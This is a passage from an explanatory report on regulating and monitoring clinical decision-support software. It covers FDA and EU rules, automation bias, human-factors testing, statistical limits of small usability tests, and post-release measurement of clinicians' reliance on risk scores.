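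The review criterion also leaves a gap when software makes recommendations. The FDA recommends disclosing inputs, methods, data and test results, but doesn't mention the judgement about benefit and harm behind a decision threshold. A company could disclose everything on that list without telling the anaesthetist why the software recommends three drugs at 77% and not at 50%.

### Less burden or more unreviewed influence

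Covington supports the change mainly for practical reasons. It argues that the 2022 guidance seemed to require a list of options even when only one was appropriate, which made it hard for developers to follow both the guidance and good clinical practice. Some critics, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

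Experiments with clinicians in radiology and sepsis support part of this case, because lists were no safer than single answers. A developer who adds weaker options to a good recommendation only to avoid regulation could make the software worse. There is also little obvious benefit in requiring FDA review for software that does the same calculation as a well-tested score on a printed card.

The objection is that a risk score can influence care without recommending anything. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if developers haven't properly validated them. They also question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of safety, and find it unusual that the agency made such large changes without seeking public comment. The biased model that Jabbour and colleagues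 tested lowered clinicians' accuracy without giving treatment advice. That model read X-rays and would still count as a device, but a biased score based on medical records could presumably mislead clinicians too.

*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* makes the same objection about NarxCare, software that gives clinicians a proprietary score for a patient's opioid risk. The article cites mounting reports of clinicians denying patients pain treatment because of their scores, but these reports don't show how often this happens or whether the clinicians would have prescribed the drugs without the score. The article also argues that NarxCare escapes review before release even though its users may be unable to examine the basis for a score. If they can't, NarxCare fails the review criterion and shouldn't benefit from the new discretion. But the developer initially decides whether its product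 meets the criteria, so a mistake may come to light only after clinicians have used the product.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a clinician who can review the basis for a score will notice when the score is wrong. The explanations that Jabbour and colleagues tested did little to help clinicians notice, and some errors don't show on the screen. An anaesthetist could understand the whole Utrecht formula without knowing that its predictions were too high for her hospital's patients. Leniency is easier to defend for a published formula that independent researchers have tested than for a proprietary score that only its seller has tested, but the FDA's policy does not make this distinction.

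Language models make independent review harder still. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that they can't meet the review criterion, because a model's written explanation is another output rather than a record of how it reached its answer, and its citations may be invented or may not support the claim. However, the FDA's recommendations mainly concern inputs, general methods, data and testing. They don't require a record of each calculation, so a developer might satisfy them without solving this problem. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) advises developers who use language models to consider whether users can get enough information about the training data to carry out a review.

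As a safeguard, the Cures Act lets the US health secretary bring software back under device regulation after giving notice, taking public comment, and finding that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That could help with a product already known to be dangerous, but it doesn't replace testing before release.

### The evidence behind the FDA's account of automation bias

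Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The guidance does cite only one paper on the subject, M. L. Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*. Cooley objects that the paper predates the widespread use of smartphones and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time.

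Neither point shows that the FDA is wrong. Experiments with doctors have since found that wrong advice can lower their accuracy, and doctors who are used to urgent decisions may still have little time to check software. A better objection is that the FDA can't determine which outputs are dangerous in medicine from one aviation-era source. The radiology and sepsis experiments cast doubt on the older guidance's claim that a single answer leads to more automation bias than a list. The FDA dropped that claim from its discussion of the support criterion in January 2026, according to Gonzalez and Newberger, but it still accepts lists and not single outputs.

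The FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias is plausible but needs better evidence. The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues put every clinician under the same time pressure, so it can't show whether urgency has this effect. An experiment could test the claim directly by giving clinicians the same wrong advice and allowing some 30 seconds and others ten minutes to decide.

### Directiveness as a measure of risk

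In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed scale on which risk rises as software becomes more directive or autonomous and as the consequences of a wrong output become more serious. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels of activity: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous.

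The FDA's request for feedback on generative AI-enabled medical devices is much closer than the 2022 guidance to how clinical researchers think about directiveness. The non-directive example in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a risk score for a future cardiovascular event, a kind of output that the 2022 guidance grouped with directives. The FDA also recognises that non-directive and action-directing outputs may lie on a continuum, and that a chatbot may become more directive as a conversation goes on. A developer who tests only the first reply could therefore underestimate how directive the product is.

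The discussion paper is not guidance, and Covington notes that it does not settle which generative AI products are devices. The FDA is accepting comments until 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500.

### Informing and driving decisions in European law

European device law covers more decision support software than American law does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa by default, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. The Utrecht tool would probably be a device whether it showed only a percentage or added a recommendation. Software that checks for drug interactions can also be a device in the EU, whereas the FDA lists it among its non-device examples. European law relies on intended purpose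 too, and the article identifies the same weakness in that approach. A developer may intend its software only to inform a decision, but the software's actual influence depends on how clinicians behave.

The EU AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, a term the article itself uses. The FDA instead uses automation bias to help decide which software to regulate. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, since even AI-trained doctors did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The EU duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

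## Human-factors testing before release

Before releasing decision support, a developer can run human-factors tests, watching clinicians use it in realistic conditions to check whether they can do so safely and correctly. These tests are good at finding numbers that clinicians misread and alerts they miss. They were not designed to measure reliance, although a developer could extend them to do so.

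American developers work from the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The agency revised this guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the changes mainly concern definitions and documentation, not the testing. The international standard is IEC 62366-1 (2015). A 2020 amendment addressed 22 issues without fundamentally changing the process, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *SS IEC 62366-1 Amendment 1* (2020). The Johner Institute considers the FDA's requirements and the standard very similar. The final test is called "human factors validation testing" by the FDA and "summative evaluation" in the standard.

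### From a list of tasks to a final test

The developer starts by describing the users, the setting and everything users will see or hear. For the Utrecht nausea tool, the users might be senior anaesthetists and residents working in an operating theatre with alarms and frequent interruptions. If the two groups would use the tool differently, the FDA treats them as separate user populations and expects the developer to test both.

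Next, the developer lists every task and works out what could happen if a user did it wrongly or not at all. A task is critical if an error could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. The FDA recommends judging tasks by the severity of the harm because the probability of an error is very hard to determine in advance. Noticing a sepsis alert is a critical task. Reading a nausea score might not be, unless misreading it could lead a clinician to give a drug that is dangerous for that patient.

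The developer then runs formative tests, which are small trials of an unfinished design. Clinicians might think aloud as they try the software, or use it on a simulated patient. When a test reveals a problem, the FDA prefers a design change over an added warning, and either over instructions or training, because people forget what they learned and may not have the manual with them.

One design change the FDA suggests is automating steps where users tend to make errors. For decision support, this could mean making the output more directive. If anaesthetists keep choosing too few drugs after reading "77%", a developer could replace the percentage with "Give three antiemetics". The anaesthetists could no longer misread the percentage, but they would have less information to help them notice a wrong recommendation. The FDA recommends testing every such change for new hazards, but a developer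 who tests only for misreadings will miss this hazard.

The final test uses the finished design and covers all the critical tasks. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user population, normally living in the United States and not employed by the developer. They should get the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour or so before the test, since people forget some of their training. They no longer think aloud, because clinicians don't do that at work. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it does harm. Afterwards, they ask participants what they understood and why they made each error.

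The developer uses these answers to find the cause of each error. If a redesign could prevent a serious error, the developer should make and test it. The FDA will not accept a promise of extra training without evidence that the training works. Some errors still remain. In one of the FDA's examples, people testing a blood glucose meter had read the warning about infection but didn't disinfect their skin, because "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept this risk, since further redesign probably wouldn't change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk.

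### Misread scores and correct but deferential use

Several of the FDA's hypothetical examples could happen with a risk score. In one, a user misreads a display because the text is too small or faint. In another, a user doesn't respond to an alarm in the next room because she can't hear it. In a third, a user ignores a genuine warning because the device has given repeated false alarms, which could easily happen with sepsis alerts.

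Questions after the test can reveal misunderstandings that observers can't see. For example, a score of 20 from Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 20% risk. A developer could ask doctors what a score of 20 means, and change the display if many of them answer "a 20% chance of sepsis".

But a clinician can pass all of these checks and still defer too much. Suppose the record of the 66-year-old woman having shoulder surgery wrongly lists her as a day patient when she is staying overnight. The Utrecht formula puts her risk of nausea at 30%, but with the correct entry it would be 58%. The treatment threshold is 40%, so the software shows "30%: no preventive drug". The anaesthetist notices the message, reads it correctly, understands what 30% means and gives no drug. The observer records no difficulty, even though the patient should have had a preventive drug.

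It isn't clear that this counts as a use error. In 2016 the FDA defined a use error partly as an action that differs from what the manufacturer expected, and this anaesthetist followed the display's instruction. It isn't "abnormal use" either, because Research Collective reports that the revised guidance limits that term to deliberate acts that violate normal use. According to the IEC (2020), the international standard covers the risks of both correct use and use errors, so a developer could reasonably examine over-reliance under either heading.

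In human-factors testing, the developer could list "check whether the recommendation suits this patient" as a critical task. The FDA already encourages developers to test rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm, and a wrong recommendation is one of these.

### A test that measures reliance

A fuller test would present each patient case with right output, wrong output and no output, and would word the right and wrong outputs in both assistive and directive form. The table shows the five versions for the woman having shoulder surgery, who should get a preventive drug.

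| Version | What the anaesthetist sees |
|---|---|
| No output | The patient's record only |
| Assistive, right | "58%" |
| Assistive, wrong | "30%" |
| Directive, right | "58%: give a preventive drug" |
| Directive, wrong | "30%: no preventive drug" |

The directive versions keep the percentage, so the two forms differ only in the recommendation. Both wrong versions come from the same false entry in the record, which an anaesthetist could discover by looking at the bed booking. The test should leave her to look for the booking herself.

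An anaesthetist who saw the recommendations could work out the threshold and apply it to percentages shown alone, so each anaesthetist should see only one of the two forms. The developer could randomly assign half of the anaesthetists to each form and give everyone 18 patients: six without output, six with correct output and six with incorrect output. The patients without output would come first, before anyone could learn the threshold. Each patient would appear without output to some anaesthetists and with correct or incorrect output to others, so that no version got all the easy cases. Experts would agree on the right treatment for each patient beforehand.

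With this plan, half of the outputs would be wrong, and participants would soon become suspicious. Adding 30 patients with correct outputs, spread over several sessions, would reduce the share of wrong outputs to one in seven. That is still high for a good tool, but lower than in most experiments with planted errors. The errors should resemble those the model makes, including moderate ones, and some should be recommendations for unnecessary drugs. To make the time pressure realistic, the developer could measure how long anaesthetists take over this decision in theatre, use that as the time limit, and include the usual interruptions.

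The results would show how much each form helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Suppose that, compared with no output, the percentage alone raises the share of correct decisions by 5 points when it is right and lowers it by 4 when it is wrong. The recommendation raises it by 12 points and lowers it by 20 (all four figures are invented). If the model is wrong for a fraction e of patients, the two forms do equally well when

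5(1 − e) − 4e = 12(1 − e) − 20e,

which gives e = 7/23, or about 30%. A hospital whose model was wrong less often than that would get more correct decisions from the recommendation, even though it causes much more over-reliance. But this calculation treats every wrong decision as equally bad. If following a wrong recommendation tends to cause more serious harm than the other mistakes, the model would have to be more accurate to justify it.

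### What 15 clinicians can and can't show

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 participants on a study by Faulkner (2003), in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that none of 15 users runs into it is 0.8^15, or about 4%, but if it affects one user in 20, the chance rises to 46%. The FDA warns that such calculations unrealistically assume all users are equally likely to have a given problem.

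The FDA describes the final test as mainly qualitative. It is meant to find the causes of errors so that the developer can fix them, not to measure how often errors happen. This makes sense for a faint display, which the developer should fix whether it confuses 10% or 30% of users. Frequency matters more for over-reliance, because no design is likely to eliminate it, and a hospital choosing between two forms of decision support needs to know how often each misleads clinicians.

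Suppose that each of 15 anaesthetists sees one wrong recommendation and none of them follows it. If the true rate of following is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^15. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/15) = 0.22.

If none of the 15 clinicians in a test follows a wrong recommendation, the result is still compatible with clinicians following up to 22% of such recommendations. If three follow it, the estimate is 20%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 4% to 48%, so a developer could not tell whether over-reliance was rare or affected almost half of clinicians.

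These intervals also overstate what the test shows about reliance, since some anaesthetists would have made the same wrong decision unaided. Suppose that six of 15 decide wrongly with the wrong recommendation, compared with three of another 15 who see no output. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6/15 + 0.2 × 0.8/15) = 0.16.

The approximate 95% interval runs from −12 to 52 points, so even a doubling of the error rate could be due to chance.

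To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 20% to 30%, the developer would need about 290 decisions made with wrong output and 290 made without it. If each anaesthetist makes six of each, the developer would need about 49 anaesthetists for each form of output, and more if some are much easier to mislead than others. Showing that one form causes more over-reliance than the other would usually take a larger study. Studies of this size are feasible, since several of the vignette experiments recruited hundreds of clinicians, but they are much larger than an ordinary usability test.

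### What developers have to show the FDA

A developer may have to do human-factors work even if it doesn't have to submit the results. In May 2026 the FDA finalised a separate guidance on what to submit, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which took effect on 1 August. The table summarises the guidance's three categories, with examples from the town hall on it.

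| Category | When it applies | What the developer submits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device, with no change to its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling | A conclusion and short summary | A better algorithm for detecting lesions in the gut |
| 2 | No new or affected critical tasks, or good reasons not to submit a final test | A detailed rationale | A simple blood lancet, similar to those already on sale |
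| 3 | Critical tasks that call for new test data | A full report, including the final test | A drug pump with a new touchscreen |

In the first example, the FDA treats an improved algorithm as having no effect on human factors if the screen looks the same. But doctors may check an algorithm's output less when it makes fewer errors, and the remaining errors may affect different patients or be harder to spot. A test of the old version might therefore be a poor guide to over-reliance on the new one.

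The choice between categories 2 and 3 can depend on how complex the interface is, how long people have used similar ones safely, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Suppose a company sold the Utrecht percentage as a regulated device and wanted to add "Give three antiemetics". This would change the interface, and choosing the drugs could be a critical task because some antiemetics can disturb the heart rhythm. The company could argue, as with the lancet, that the interface is too simple to need a new test. But a busy anaesthetist might follow one line of text without checking it because it is so easy to read.

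Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects the FDA and companies to disagree about some of these judgements. She advises companies to be ready to share even test results they think they don't have to submit, because FDA reviewers usually expect to see them. The FDA's electronic submission form now also asks every applicant to choose a category, so more companies may run a final test.

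Some developers may also need usability testing to show that their software meets the review criterion for non-device decision support. For that criterion, the FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading clinicians. Asking clinicians to find the list of inputs would be a weak test, because someone who can find it when asked may never open it at work. A better test would measure whether anaesthetists, shown a patient history marked on screen as the software's estimate, asked the patient about it before acting on the advice.

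After simulated testing, researchers often try a tool on a small scale in real care. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting early clinical studies of AI decision support, researchers should describe their human-factors methods, how usable the tool was and how users' performance changed with experience. They should also report how often users agreed with the software, why they departed from its advice and whether it changed their minds. Researchers can observe a change of mind only if clinicians answer before they see the output. As a reporting guideline, DECIDE-AI does not require researchers to collect that first answer or to include a group without the software. The FDA cautions that participants in clinical studies usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. An anaesthetist who knows that researchers will review her decisions may check the software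 more carefully than she would a year after its release.

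## Measuring clinicians' response after release

Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing data on a product's performance and use after its release. It needs to cover clinicians' reliance on the software because their habits can change after a pilot study, and a hospital that monitors only the software's accuracy would miss the change.

### What to record

The table shows what a hospital would need to record for each patient if it used a directive version of the Utrecht nausea tool. The entries are invented.

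| Item | Example | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output and its form | "58%: give two antiemetics"; model version 2; smoking status estimated | Different wordings of the same prediction can have different effects |
| Whether the clinician saw it | Opened at 09:20 | An unread recommendation is a different problem from a rejected one |
| Plan before seeing it | No drug | Shows whether the clinician changed her mind |
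| Plan after seeing it | One drug | Shows partial adherence |
| Action | Dexamethasone given at 10:05 | Plans and actions can differ |
| Reason for any override | Ondansetron unsuitable because of heart rhythm | Separates a good reason from a missed message |
| Outcome | Vomited at 18:00 | Needed to check the prediction and the benefit |

The clinician's plan before seeing the output is the hardest item to collect, because clinicians rarely write down their plans before acting. Asking every time would slow them down, so the hospital could ask about a random one in 20 patients. Being asked may make clinicians think harder. The hospital can check for this by comparing their final decisions for these patients with their final decisions for the others.

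The hospital also needs to calculate predictions for patients whose clinicians won't see them. Kappen and colleagues recommend collecting every predictor for these patients too, even if some are costly or invasive to measure. Without these predictions, the hospital can't compare how clinicians treat patients with the same risk, such as 58%, when they see the figure and when they don't.

### Four measures from one log

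Suppose a log contains 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 were right and 100 were wrong. Clinicians followed 810 of the right ones and 70 of the wrong ones. The hospital can calculate:

- agreement = recommendations followed / all recommendations = 880 / 1,000 = 88%
- over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong ones = 70 / 100 = 70%
- under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right ones = 90 / 900 = 10%
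- net influence = share of clinicians who take the recommended action when they see the output − share who take it when they don't.

Clinicians followed 70% of the wrong advice. The overall agreement rate of 88% obscures this because most of the advice was right. If clinicians who don't see the output take the same action in 80% of comparable cases, the output's net influence is 8 percentage points.

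Those 8 points could be good or bad for patients. The table shows two hospitals with the same log and the same 80% figure, even though their clinicians made different decisions.

| Clinicians taking the recommended action | 900 right recommendations | 100 wrong recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shown, both hospitals | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| Output not shown, hospital A | 760 | 40 | 800 |
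| Output not shown, hospital B | 730 | 70 | 800 |

In hospital A, the software leads to 50 more right actions and 30 more wrong ones. In hospital B, it leads to 80 more right actions and no more wrong ones, because clinicians would have made the same 70 mistakes without it. The over-reliance figure is 70% in both hospitals, even though the software adds mistakes only in hospital A. A hospital therefore has to calculate net influence separately for right and wrong advice.

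Net influence also leaves out changes that cancel each other. Suppose clinicians' first plans match the advice in 800 of the 1,000 cases. After seeing the advice, they switch to the recommended action in 100 of the other 200 cases but move away from it in 20 of the 800. Their decisions again match the advice in 880 cases, although the output changed 120 decisions rather than 80. Detecting this requires a record of clinicians' plans both before and after they see the advice.

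If clinicians opened half of the recommendations and the unopened ones had no effect, an overall influence of 8 points would mean an influence of about 16 points for the opened ones. Directly comparing opened recommendations with unopened ones could be misleading, because clinicians may open the advice mainly for patients they are already worried about.

For an assistive output, the hospital can instead compare how steeply treatment increases with predicted risk when clinicians see that risk as a percentage and when they don't, as the Utrecht trial did.

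### Silent running and staggered introduction

A hospital can find out what clinicians would do without the output by running the software silently before launch. The software logs its recommendations but doesn't display them, and the hospital counts how often clinicians' decisions match them. Penda's shadow mode ran silently for some clinicians while others could see the warnings. A silent period also lets the hospital check the model's calibration before anyone acts on its predictions.

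Patients' care is no worse than before during the silent period, but the software may identify someone in danger when clinicians can't see its predictions. The hospital could have a doctor review the most extreme predictions each day and report those patients separately. It should also keep the silent period short, because once it has enough data, it has little reason to withhold useful warnings. Comparing the periods before and after launch has the same weakness as the Utrecht before-after study, because staff and treatments may change between them.

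Staggered introduction reduces this problem. Wards switch the display on in random order, so during the rollout some have it and others don't. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) mentions a trial in Welsh primary care that introduced a score for emergency hospital admissions this way. Every ward eventually gets the software, so the main ethical concern is the delay. The delay is easy to defend if the hospital couldn't have trained all its staff at once, but harder if early results show a clear benefit. The comparison ends when the last ward switches the display on, so it can't show whether clinicians check the advice less a year later.

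### Randomly withholding the display

A hospital can keep a comparison going by withholding the output for a small random group of patients. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes repeating a short randomised test after each set number of cases to check whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital could, for example, run the test on 500 of every 10,000 patients.

Hospitals already run similar experiments inside their record systems. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes rapid randomised trials of alert designs at NYU Langone Health. According to *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, the first compared two versions of a flu vaccination alert. New wording made little difference to how often the alert appeared. The team then removed the dismissal button and suppressed the alert in procedural areas, and alerts fell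 from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, with no drop in vaccination orders. A hospital could use the same method to compare showing clinicians a percentage with showing them a recommendation.

Wrong advice is fairly rare, so too small a group will give an imprecise estimate of its effect. If hospital A withheld the display for 200 patients, only about 20 of them would have had a wrong recommendation. The software's true effect on wrong actions is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 7 to 53. The interval would be even wider if a few clinicians accounted for most of the mistakes.

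The screen should display "score not shown" for these patients. An anaesthetist who is used to seeing warnings might otherwise take a blank space to mean that the risk is low.

A year of using the software may also change how clinicians decide without it. Suppose that 80% took the recommended action during the silent period. A year after launch, 88% take it when they see the advice and 72% when the hospital withholds it. The software's net influence is then 16 points measured against the withheld group, but 8 points measured against the silent period. The 8-point difference may only be making up for skill that clinicians have lost. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends tracking unassisted performance after people have used AI, partly to catch such a decline. A hospital with both a silent period and a later withheld group can do this, provided its patients and guidelines haven't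 changed much.

### When withholding is ethical

Chislett and colleagues discuss hold-out sets, groups of patients whose doctors don't receive a risk score. These sets are mainly meant to provide clean data for updating a model, but researchers can also use a randomly chosen set to measure the model's effect. Patients in a hold-out set can still have any treatment, though their doctors have less information when choosing one.

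They compare SPARRA, which estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency admission within a year, with Epic's sepsis score, which concerns people who are already in hospital and may need treatment within minutes. GPs get SPARRA scores monthly, use much other information, and have no fixed action to take. Any harm from withholding a SPARRA score would probably be small and slow. Withholding the sepsis score, they argue, would be a "gross violation" of research ethics, even with the patient's consent.

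Chislett and colleagues' argument assumes that clinicians treat patients better with the score than without it. That is uncertain for a sepsis alert that often arrives too late or that most staff don't acknowledge. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, a randomised comparison at launch could be fairer to patients than using it for everyone. They accept that there can be such uncertainty when a model is first deployed, but not once researchers have established that it works. The best time for a randomised test is therefore before clinicians come to depend on the software.

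Asking for consent could bias the comparison, because people who volunteer to go without a score may differ from those who don't. Randomising whole hospitals gives all patients in one hospital the same care, but makes that care depend on where they live. Ethics boards have sometimes waived consent for low-risk trials. *Study protocol for the Anesthesiology Control Tower* describes a trial that randomised operating rooms each day, for which the board waived consent because it considered the risk minimal. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* quotes another waiver, granted because the alert supplemented standard care, required no response and was unlikely to cause harm. These reasons support a waiver for adding an alert more than for removing one that clinicians have learned to expect.

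Withholding the Utrecht tool's percentage for one patient in 20 seems easy to defend, because the anaesthetist can still give every drug and the likely harm is some avoidable nausea.

### Why a useful score can look wrong

Suppose the Utrecht model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 60% risk of being sick without preventive drugs. Their anaesthetists see the figure and give each patient two drugs, each of which prevents a quarter of the episodes that would otherwise occur. About 338 patients (600 × 0.75 × 0.75) then become sick. The hospital observes a rate of 34% instead of the predicted 60%, so the model looks badly calibrated even though its prediction was right and the treatment worked.

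Using these data to "correct" the model is dangerous. The new version gives similar patients a risk of 34%, below the hospital's 40% threshold. Anaesthetists then stop giving the drugs, and 60% of the patients become sick. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe the same danger for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Women with high scores take aspirin, which lowers their risk, so a model refitted to their outcomes could underestimate the risk of similar women later.

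Conversely, a harmful score can look accurate. If doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor predicted prognosis, more of those patients may die, which seems to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such a model can still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after release. It also proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the change couldn't help. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat unchanged calibration as proof of success. Poor calibration doesn't prove success either, since the patients or the usual treatment may have changed.

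### Correcting for treatment

The simplest correction is to check calibration in the patients whose scores were randomly withheld, since the score can't have influenced their treatment. These patients still get usual care, so the check works for a model that predicts risk under usual care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh the harm to patients who go without a score against the harm from updating it with too little data. Under their assumptions, the total harm can be kept from growing faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. With eight times the population, the total harm would be at most about four times as large, or half as much per patient. The method is therefore easier to justify in large health systems than in small hospitals.

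Where withholding isn't acceptable, a hospital might check only the patients who received no preventive treatment. This can mislead, because clinicians choose whom to treat. The table gives an invented example with 100 patients, all with a predicted risk of 60%. The prediction doesn't account for which of them will need heavy doses of opioids, but the anaesthetists know this and treat most of those patients.

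| | Heavy opioids planned | Heavy opioids not planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| True risk without preventive drugs | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Left untreated | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Untreated patients who become sick | 7 | 20 | 27 |
| Weight for each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted number sick | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Among the untreated patients, 27 of 50 (54%) become sick, so the model seems to overpredict risk. The hospital can correct for this by weighting each untreated patient by the number of similar patients she represents. Only one in five patients with planned opioids went untreated, so each of them counts five times. The weighted rate is 60%, which matches the prediction.

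The correction works only if the record includes the anaesthetists' reasons for treating, in this case the planned opioids. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, also warn that the right weights are hard to estimate when clinicians' trust in the software is changing. If clinicians come to treat almost everyone with a high score, the few untreated patients have to represent all the treated ones.

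Feng and colleagues propose looking for changes over time instead of measuring the exact error. If the untreated patients' risk is always 6 points lower than that of all patients with the same score, a fall in their risk from 54% to 44% would still show a real change of 10 points. This requires a constant gap, but the gap may change if anaesthetists begin to rely on the score more. The researchers also used simulations to explore how over-trust can delay the discovery that a model has deteriorated. When they tested the method on data from a nausea risk calculator, it raised an alarm about the calculator's calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version of the calculator that they retrained continually stayed well calibrated.

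### Judging whether the advice was right

The worked log depends on knowing which 100 recommendations were wrong. In practice, once a clinician has followed a recommendation, it is often impossible to tell whether it was wrong. If an anaesthetist gives two drugs as recommended and the patient feels well, the drugs may have worked or the patient may never have needed them. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and sepsis never develops, the alert may have been false or the antibiotics may have prevented it.

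Rejecting advice can also make it harder to check. A doctor who dismisses a warning of possible cancer may not order a biopsy, so nobody learns whether the warning was right until much later. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, trace this problem, called verification bias, to earlier research on diagnostic tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the true answers needed for monitoring are often delayed, expensive or unavailable.

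Some errors are easy to confirm, such as a recommendation based on a false smoking history. For the rest, the hospital could ask experts to judge a random sample of recommendations, using only what was known when the clinician decided and without being told what she did. The sample needs to include recommendations that clinicians followed. In the worked log, a hospital that reviewed only the 120 overrides would find 30 wrong recommendations and miss the 70 wrong ones that clinicians followed.

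Even careful reviewers can make over-reliance look higher than it is. Suppose they identify all 100 wrong recommendations but also mistakenly call 5% of the right ones wrong. That adds 45 recommendations to the "wrong" group. Clinicians followed about 40 of those 45, so over-reliance would appear to be about 76% instead of 70%. Having two experts review each case separately would help, although the Nigerian study showed that doctors who read the notes can disagree with those who examined the patient.

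### What regulators collect

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, which stores the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset of 823 devices. Nearly two-thirds concerned two types of product: a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't say whether the person reporting was a health professional.

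Even with better forms, these reports would not measure reliance. Each report describes a single case, and Babic and colleagues point out that poor calibration shows up only across many patients. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues add that a device that shows risk as log odds could cause frequent misdiagnoses even when its software works as designed, because most people can't convert log odds into a probability.

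Recalls don't make up for the lack of measurement after release. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching report for 826 devices, including 22 of the recalled ones. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

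Usage problems, meaning that people did not use the device as the manufacturer expected, were the most commonly reported problem and affected 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Ren and colleagues write that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that the same devices had both a usage report and a recall. As in human-factors testing, an anaesthetist who simply follows a wrong recommendation would probably not count as misusing the software.

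In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect changes in their inputs and outputs. *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published by In Compliance, lists human-AI interaction and user experience among the topics. The request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, states that it does not set out proposed or final regulatory expectations. Neither the request nor the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI requires a manufacturer to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

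Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including effective human oversight. A provider that measured only the model's accuracy would struggle to show that clinicians were still overseeing it, so there is a good argument for measuring their reliance on it too. But the article doesn't specify a measure of reliance, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

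### Monitoring non-device software

Non-device decision support falls outside the FDA's device reporting rules, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some long-term risk scores. In practice, monitoring these tools falls mainly to the hospitals that use them and the companies that sell them.

US hospitals have some information to start with. The federal health technology office, ASTP/ONC, certifies electronic record software, and its current rules require developers that supply predictive decision support as part of certified software to provide details about it, often called a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), these details include the tool's output, intended use and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers must make this information available to users in plain language.

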